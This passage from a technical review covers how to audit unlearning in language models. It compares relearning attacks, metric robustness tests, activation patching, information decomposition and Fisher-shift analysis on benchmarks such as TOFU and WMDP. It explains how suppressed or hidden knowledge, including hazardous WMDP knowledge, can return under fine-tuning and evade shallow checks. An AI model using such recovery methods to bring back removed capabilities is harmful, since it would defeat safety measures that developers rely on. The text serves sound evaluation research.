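Very fast recovery can be just as hard to interpret. In a controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a memorized secret, then trained it on the secret itself. After one kind of edit, a single training step raised the secret's probability above 0.90. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step "was not removed".

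The step counts alone don't establish that. The other edits took two or three steps, and the unedited model, which still had the secret, took two. The comparison also lacks a model that had never learned the secret. If such a model needed hundreds of steps, relearning in one step would be strong evidence of a hidden memory, but if it needed only three, the result would be very weak evidence.

By contrast, when the model was fine-tuned on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 for all fifty steps. The model would therefore have passed a test that used only benign relearning.

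### A combined protocol and a worked example

These experiments suggest the following procedure for facts that researchers have taught a model themselves:

1. Choose facts that nobody can guess, and confirm that a retrained model scores at chance on them.
2. Split the forget set. Use one part for retraining and the other for the target questions.
3. Write further relearning sets that vary topic and sentence form separately.
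4. Fine-tune the base, unlearned and retrained models on every set for the same number of steps, so that larger sets don't get more training. Choose the learning rate on questions outside the test.
5. Report the whole curve, since an answer can appear partway through a run and then vanish, as a book title did for Hu, Fu and colleagues.
6. Subtract the retrained model's gain and give a confidence interval. Repeat everything with several independently trained models.

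The numbers in this example are invented. A developer teaches a model the birthplaces of 1,000 fictitious people, with each birthplace chosen at random from four towns, and then applies unlearning to 400 of them. The target questions ask where 200 of those 400 people were born. The base model answers 96 per cent correctly, the unlearned model 27 per cent and the retrained model 25 per cent.

Four relearning sets contain new facts about where people went to school. Each set covers either the 200 target people or people the model should remember, and is written either in the form of the target questions or in ordinary prose. A fifth set gives the birthplaces of the other 200 forgotten people, in the form of the target questions. The middle columns show the unlearned model's accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows leakage in points after 80 steps.

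| Relearning set | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps | Retrained, 80 steps | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target people, same form | 44 | 60 | 63 | 38 | 23 |
| Target people, prose | 31 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 0 |
| Other people, same form | 40 | 52 | 50 | 26 | 22 |
| Other people, prose | 28 | 29 | 28 | 26 | 0 |
| Other forgotten birthplaces | 62 | 81 | 84 | 26 | 56 |

Training on prose about the target people raised the scores of both the unlearned model and the retrained model by 12 points, so the unlearned model's gain is not evidence of recovery through a shared topic. The developer rechecked the data and found that too many people went to school in the town where they were born, so both models could guess.

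Among the first four sets, leakage averages 22.5 points when the form matches and zero when it doesn't. It averages 11.5 points for sets about the target people and 11 for sets about other people. In this example, shared form restores answers, and shared topic has no visible effect.

With only 200 questions, the 95 per cent intervals for leakage are wide. The interval is 22 ± 13 points for other people in the same form and 0 ± 13 for prose about the target people, so the test could have missed a ten-point effect from the prose. These intervals treat the four accuracies in each leakage figure as independent, which probably makes them too wide. Narrowing them to ± 5 points would take nearly 1,300 questions, more than three times as many as in TOFU's largest forget set.

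The fifth set shows how much knowledge was still hidden, nearly all of which a developer who had tried only the prose sets would have missed. If the base model again scores 96 per cent after the same training, the recovery rate is 84/96, or 88 per cent. Subtracting the retrained model's 26 per cent from both scores gives 58/70, or 83 per cent.

### Where the tests fall short

Even this small example is slow to run. Five relearning sets, three models and three repetitions make 45 runs. Chen and colleagues' shortest relearning run took about half an hour for a one-billion-parameter model and over an hour for one with 14 billion. At that speed, the example would take almost a day with models of the smaller size, and trying six learning rates, as Deeb and Roger did, would take more than five days.

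A score that is easier to compute than a relearning test could help auditors decide which models to test. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) computes such a score before any relearning. Among models unlearned with the same method, the score's correlation with later recovery was 0.45 in one version and 0.71 in another. It barely predicted which individual facts would return, so it can't replace the relearning test when a particular person's data is at stake.

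Without a retrained model, as is usual for knowledge from ordinary training, the test depends entirely on the independence of the facts.

Retraining on $T$ can also fail if unlearning hides each fact separately. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that suppresses each fact in a different part of the network, so restoring one does not restore the others. *Layered Unlearning* deliberately takes a step toward this by building separate inhibitors for different parts of the data. MCU might do something similar, because Xiao and colleagues describe the directions it changes as holding information specific to single examples. A low score after retraining is therefore consistent with either real removal or facts hidden one by one.

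Skills don't divide into independent facts, so anyone who practises half the exercises in a programming course will get better at the other half. Deeb and Roger therefore dropped skill-based questions from WMDP, such as those asking which inputs make a piece of code return a certain value. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, study the unlearning of whole capabilities and measure how fast they return. Their method slowed recovery under several attacks, but strong enough fine-tuning partly restored the capabilities. Without a comparison to a similar model that never had the capability, it is hard to tell how much of that was recovery and how much was new learning.

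Some developers may also not need to remove the information. If a company keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning, its users can't run any of these attacks, and it may be enough that no prompt brings the information out. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires, but they reply that resistance to prompts is hard to measure, because nobody can try every prompt, and that developers have overestimated it before. The objection mostly fails for models with published weights, since anyone can fine-tune them. Deeb and Roger ask researchers to state whether a new method aims to remove information or only to make it harder to reach.

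## Measurements inside the model and tests of the metrics themselves

Relearning tests are slow, so auditors would like a score they can measure directly from a model. To check whether they can trust the score, they can apply it to models whose training history they know.

### Testing a metric on known models

Dorna and colleagues ran this check on 12 metrics as part of OpenUnlearning, their software for comparing unlearning methods. They trained 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the facts in TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, presenting them as questions and answers, biographies or paraphrases. They trained another 30 on similar text without those facts.

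A metric's faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher for knowledge than a randomly chosen model from the second. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Robustness concerns what happens to the score when the model changes. The researchers took about 400 models unlearned with eight methods. For each metric, they kept the models that counted as unlearned by that metric and had lost no more than 20 per cent of their utility. They then either reduced the weights to 4-bit precision (quantization), which adds no information, or fine-tuned the model on the forget set itself. If $m$ is the score before the change, $m'$ the score after it and $\Delta = m' - m$, the two robustness scores are

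$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'}, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{retrained}}{\Delta_{unlearned}}, 1\right).$$

If fine-tuning raises the retrained model's score by 0.02 and the unlearned model's by 0.10, $R$ is 0.2. The unlearned model probably still had much of the knowledge, and the metric had not detected it.

The table shows eight of the 12 metrics. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

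| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the stored answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
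| Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The Truth Ratio separated the two groups best, but many of the models that passed this test regained the knowledge much faster than a retrained model learned it. Min-K and Min-K++ are membership-inference tests, which use a text's least probable tokens to infer whether it was in the training data. Min-K also separated the groups well, but quantizing a model, with no other change, often reversed its result. ROUGE separated the groups less well, as expected, since it rewards stock phrasing.

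Extraction strength, which came first, measures how much of the stored answer a model must be given before it completes the rest. The model therefore receives the opening that unlearning may have suppressed, much as it does in template injection. But the score can still make a hidden name look forgotten. The answer about the author from Kuwait City has nineteen words before the three-word name. A model that had lost only the opening would complete the name after those nineteen words and score $1 - 19/22$, or 0.14, counting in words. The retrained TOFU models that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested averaged about 0.06, so keeping the whole name raises the score only slightly.

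The differences between the best metrics are also small. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a margin of error of about 0.07, although comparisons between metrics are somewhat more precise because every metric is scored on the same models.

A bigger problem is that none of these 60 models has facts that unlearning has hidden, which is the case an auditor most needs to detect. They either learned the facts openly or never learned them. The robustness test probably includes models with hidden facts, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are. Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays stored in its frozen layers would be a useful addition, because its makers knew the birthdays were still there. Thirty such models would make the test of faithfulness much harder.

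The results also depend on how one defines robustness. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point out that quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whether or not it has the fact. The formula for $Q$ gives full marks for any fall. Their version penalizes changes in both directions:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{unlearned} - \Delta_{retrained}|}{|\Delta_{unlearned}| + |\Delta_{retrained}|}.$$

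A metric whose value falls from 0.4 to 0.3 after quantization scores 1 under the old formula and 0.86 under the new one. With the new formulas and 150 models of the same size, extraction strength still ranked first among the original 12 metrics, but the Truth Ratio dropped from joint third to ninth and Min-K rose from tenth to fifth. The faithfulness score for exact memorization also fell, from 0.90 to 0.82, although the definition of faithfulness had not changed.

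### Copying activations between models

Lee and colleagues also propose the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which measures whether the base model can still produce a fact when it must use the unlearned model's activations.

Suppose the forgotten fact is that an author writes "historical fiction". The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Give the base model the question and the stored answer, and record the log-probability of each token of "historical fiction" given the correct words before it.
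2. Give the retrained model the same text. Copy its activations from one layer into the base model, at the positions that predict the genre, and let the base model's later layers finish the calculation. Record how far the average log-probability falls, and call this $\Delta^{ret}_l$ for layer $l$.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep those where the fall is greater than 0.05. These are the layers where the base model has information that the retrained model lacks.
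4. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get $\Delta^{unl}_l$.

The score for the fact is a weighted average over the layers that remain:

$$UDS = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{ret}_l \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta^{unl}_l / \Delta^{ret}_l,\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{ret}_l}.$$

The clip function sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means the base model performs as well with the unlearned model's activations as with its own, so the fact is still in them. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations help the base model no more than the retrained model's do.

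Lee and colleagues give an example from a model trained to prefer refusals. At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the information was still there. The logit lens, an older technique that converts each layer's activations directly into word predictions, gave a score of 0.801 for the same fact, which would suggest that unlearning had mostly worked. The researchers explain that unlearning had changed how the activations represent the fact, so the logit lens's fixed conversion no longer worked, but the base model's later layers could still use the altered activations.

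UDS did best of the 20 metrics compared, with a faithfulness of 0.971 and an overall score of 0.951. The logit lens came second with 0.902. UDS also gave sensible results for models trained on only part of the forget set. A model trained on none of the data for half of the authors in the forget set scored 0.496.

UDS is well suited to detecting suppressed phrasing because it supplies the correct opening and scores only the words that carry the fact. A model that has lost only the opening should therefore get a low score. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the average UDS was 0.025 for questions about people's names and 0.624 for yes-or-no questions. The training changed the model's replies about names but left nearly all the information in its activations.

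High scores are harder to interpret. Because the ratio stops at 1, a high UDS score can mean either that the fact is gone or that the activations are too badly damaged for the base model to use. RMU is designed to scramble activations, so the scrambling itself may raise its score.

The method also needs a retrained model. Without one, an auditor can still copy the unlearned model's activations and average the drops over all layers. This average ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the original method (rank correlation 0.994), but no fixed value of it corresponds to complete removal.

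### Information that two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure something different, namely whether a model's activations reveal that a text belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be 1 for a forget-set text and 0 for any other, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations of the base and unlearned models for that text. The information that each model has about $Y$ splits into a part unique to that model and a part that both share:

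$$I(Y;B) = I_{only\,B} + I_{shared}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{only\,U} + I_{shared}.$$

They call $I_{only\,B}$ unlearned knowledge, because the base model has it and the unlearned model doesn't. The shared part is residual knowledge.

To estimate the shared part, they train two simple classifiers, one on each model's final-layer activations, to predict $Y$ and to agree with each other on every text. The classifiers can be accurate while agreeing only if both models have the same usable information. The estimate is the entropy of $Y$ minus the classifiers' average loss. If half the texts come from the forget set, the entropy is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.6 bits would give an estimate of 0.4 bits of residual knowledge.

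The table shows their estimates, in bits, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the base model during training. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
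| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The retrained model had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. This control tests whether a classifier is recognizing the forgotten authors just from their names.

All five sums should be equal, because by the first equation each is the information in the base model, which is the same in every row. They range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so estimation error makes at least one of them wrong by 0.13 bits or more. Some neighbouring methods differ by less than that.

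RMU's low residual knowledge is also surprising. RMU pushes the activations for forgotten text towards one fixed vector, which should make that text easy to recognize. And when Chen, Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller TOFU model on retained data, RMU had the largest recovery of the methods compared. They used a different model, but their result is a reason not to treat low residual knowledge as a sign of safety.

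A model can also recognize a text without knowing the fact it states. A model trained to refuse has to distinguish questions about forgotten authors from other questions, so it could score high on residual knowledge even if it had lost every answer.

Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a low value doesn't rule out that a lot of information remains. They still suggest that a value near zero could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning", which a lower bound can't provide.

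Their best evidence comes from attacks on the unlearned models. One attack fine-tuned the models on a small number of harmless examples, and its success correlated with residual knowledge at 0.60 for Llama, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. The correlations for Min-K++ were between 0.39 and 0.51. If these are ordinary correlations, residual knowledge accounts for 36 to 50 per cent of the variation in the attack's success. This relationship is strong enough to help decide which models to test first, but too weak to replace the test.

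They also use the two classifiers to block individual questions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the classifiers assign to "forget set", the risk score is

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}\left(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\right).$$

For a question about the writing style of Xin Lee Williams, a forgotten TOFU author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85 and the risk was 0.82. For a question about a popular book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.17, giving a risk of 0.12. Refusing to answer high-risk questions raised forget quality for RMU from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered utility only from 0.51 to 0.49. But refusing only hides the answers, and the provider must keep the base model running to calculate $p_1$.

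### Where unlearning changes the model

TRIAGE, by Ataee and Triantafillou, compares how much unlearning changed the model's response to three kinds of text: the forgotten text, adjacent text from the same field that the model should still know, and general text from Wikipedia. For each parameter $\theta_i$, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a collection of texts $C$:

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

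This is an estimate of the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. A large value means that a small change in that parameter would have a large effect on the model's loss for those texts. The shift is the relative change in the whole list of values after unlearning:

$$\text{shift}(C) = 100 \times \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta_{base}) - F(C;\theta_{unlearned})\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta_{base})\rVert}.$$

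The adjacency gap is the shift on forgotten text minus the shift on adjacent text. TRIAGE then assigns the model to the first of these classes that fits:

1. No-op, if all three shifts are below 1.5 per cent.
2. Globally destructive, if the shift on general text is above 1 per cent and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
3. Partially localized, if the shift is larger on forgotten text than on adjacent text.
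4. Collateral dominant, in all remaining cases.

Ataee and Triantafillou used RMU to unlearn WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were 7.05 per cent on forgotten text, 6.04 per cent on adjacent text and 0.24 per cent on general text. The update isn't a no-op, because two of the shifts are above 1.5 per cent, and it isn't globally destructive, because the shift on general text is only 0.03 times the largest shift. It counts as partially localized because forgotten text shifted more than adjacent text, with an adjacency gap of 1.01 points. RMU affected neighbouring knowledge nearly as much as its target but had little effect on general text.

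Even the label "partially localized" is uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals are ±0.32 for forgotten text and ±1.19 for adjacent text, so the gap is about 1.0 ± 1.2 if the two errors are independent. The true gap could be zero or slightly negative, which would make the update "collateral dominant".

Other methods had clearer profiles. DPO caused a shift of 17.82 per cent on adjacent text but only 7.60 per cent on forgotten text. Gradient ascent affected general text most, with a shift of 15.26 per cent, compared with 4.17 per cent on forgotten text. A method's class can also change with the model, as with RMU, which was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

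A change in a model's parameters or gradients doesn't mean that a fact has been removed. The gradient for a token grows as its probability falls, so suppressing the opening of an answer can change the Fisher values even if the name after it is intact. Ataee and Triantafillou likewise say that a shift is not proof of removal. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a related score based on Fisher information separated models with and without the knowledge rather poorly, with a faithfulness of 0.712.

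The shift also doesn't reliably indicate what a user would notice. DPO had a large effect on adjacent text, but accuracy on the corresponding questions fell by only 6.6 per cent in relative terms. Across 12 methods, the adjacency gap had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the same gap calculated from accuracy. TRIAGE may be detecting damage that the questions missed, or changes that don't matter in practice.

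Ataee and Triantafillou also ran a relearning attack on 11 of the models. Models with a larger shift on forgotten text tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65), the opposite of what one would expect if larger internal changes meant more thorough removal. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a model that never forgot anything has nothing to recover. Three of the 11 models were no-ops with recoveries near zero. Five others had changed without collapsing, and they regained between 6 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between those two groups, so it is little help in choosing among models that have stopped giving the answers.

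### Giving users evidence of deletion

All these measurements are for researchers and developers. A person who asks a company to delete their data usually gets no evidence that anything happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose building such evidence into unlearning. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens, they calculate the average gap in log-probability between the base and unlearned models:

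$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{base}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{unlearned}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

If the gap is large for the data in the request and small for everything else, the provider can point to it as a sign that the request had an effect. Tiwary and colleagues call this auditability and measure it by how well the gap separates the forget set from the retain set. The user can't check the gap independently because calculating it requires both models.

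Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap for this purpose. The researchers' first tool, GapWiden, continues training until the average gap reaches about 6 on the forget set, while keeping it close to zero on the retain set. At a gap of 6, the tokens of the forgotten answer are about 400 times less likely than before, on a geometric average.

Such a large gap is bad for privacy, because unusual replies can reveal to an outsider that somebody asked for a deletion. Tiwary and colleagues measured how well an attacker could recognize forgotten topics from the model's replies, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect. GapWiden raised this score from 0.10 to 0.30 after gradient ascent and from 0.11 to 0.26 after another method, CEU.

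Their second tool, GapVeil, hides the gap from users. The base model drafts a reply, and the provider calculates the gap for that draft. If the gap is too large, the provider discards the draft, blocks most of its words and has the base model write another, up to three times. This brought the attacker's score to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method. GapVeil can also block legitimate answers. On the news half of MUSE, where forgotten and retained articles share many names and phrases, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

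With GapVeil, the base model still writes every reply and still contains the data the user wanted deleted. The unlearned model only helps to filter the replies, so the evidence of deletion concerns a model that users never talk to. This might satisfy somebody who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating a fact, but a person who asked for erasure could reasonably say that the company hasn't erased the data.

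The gap can also come from tokens other than the fact itself. If an answer has 20 tokens of stock phrasing and a four-token name, and unlearning opens a gap of 7.2 on each token of the phrasing but none on the name, the average over all 24 tokens is exactly 6. The answer would meet GapWiden's target even though unlearning had not affected the name. Calculating the gap for the name alone would avoid this problem.

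Tiwary and colleagues warn against using their approach for models with published weights, since an attacker could use the gap to work out what someone had asked to delete. So the approach doesn't help when outsiders could inspect the model themselves.

### How well the rankings carry over

Dorna et al. and Lee et al. each compared their metrics using a one-billion-parameter model and data about invented authors. Lee et al. also tested UDS on models with three and eight billion parameters, but only to check whether it was higher for models trained on less of the forget set.

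*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a reply shares with the stored answer, had the highest overall score at 0.950, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.921. The KS test was the most faithful, at 0.991, but less robust.

The relearning results differed greatly from those on the text-only models. The Truth Ratio's robustness to relearning was 0.43 for Dorna and colleagues, 0.23 for Lee and colleagues and 0.99 here. For ROUGE, the three figures were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.96. Robustness evidently depends on the models tested as well as on the metric. Chen, He and colleagues caution that the success of BLEU and ROUGE-L may depend on how closely the replies match the stored wording. They didn't test extraction strength, the best of the simple metrics on TOFU.

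Combining metrics can hide a failure that the separate scores would show. Chen, He and colleagues combined eight metrics into one forgetting score. The model with no unlearning scored 0.687, and the model trained without the data to be forgotten scored 0.696. Because the combined score barely separates these two models, it is of little use for judging models in between.

An auditor should therefore validate a metric on the kind of model and data being audited. For knowledge from ordinary training, the auditor could teach invented facts in the same style to some copies of the model but not to others. But a metric that passed this test might still fail on the real knowledge, which the model learned from many more texts.

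### Predicting recovery through shared sentence form

Nobody has shown that any of these measurements predicts recovery through shared sentence form. Dorna and colleagues and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the forget set. Goel and colleagues used harmless examples but did not vary the sentence form. TRIAGE's relearning attack was on WMDP. On TOFU, where Yoon and colleagues found the effect most clearly, most methods produced shifts close to zero. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a shift near zero could mean either that the method removed a small, shallow memory or that it did nothing.

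Yoon and colleagues came closest to making a prediction by comparing gradients and hidden states for two relearning sets, but they had already measured the effects of both sets. They didn't use the similarity to predict what new data would do or which of several unlearned models would recover most.

UDS seems the metric most worth testing, because it measures whether the name is still available once the opening is in place. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to skip relearning tests, since the score changes little when fine-tuning brings answers back. That stability isn't enough, because a score that didn't detect hidden names at all would be just as stable. A better test is whether models with lower scores later recover more names.

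The experiment would be fairly easy because Dorna and colleagues have published more than 450 of their models. Researchers could calculate UDS, extraction strength and residual knowledge for the unlearned models, then fine-tune each one on questions asking for other authors' names and count how many forgotten names return. They would need to compare models unlearned with the same method, since a developer who has already chosen a method would have little use for a score that only distinguishes RMU from gradient ascent. A second round of fine-tuning, on differently worded questions about the same other authors, would show whether the score predicts recovery through sentence form in particular or after any further training.
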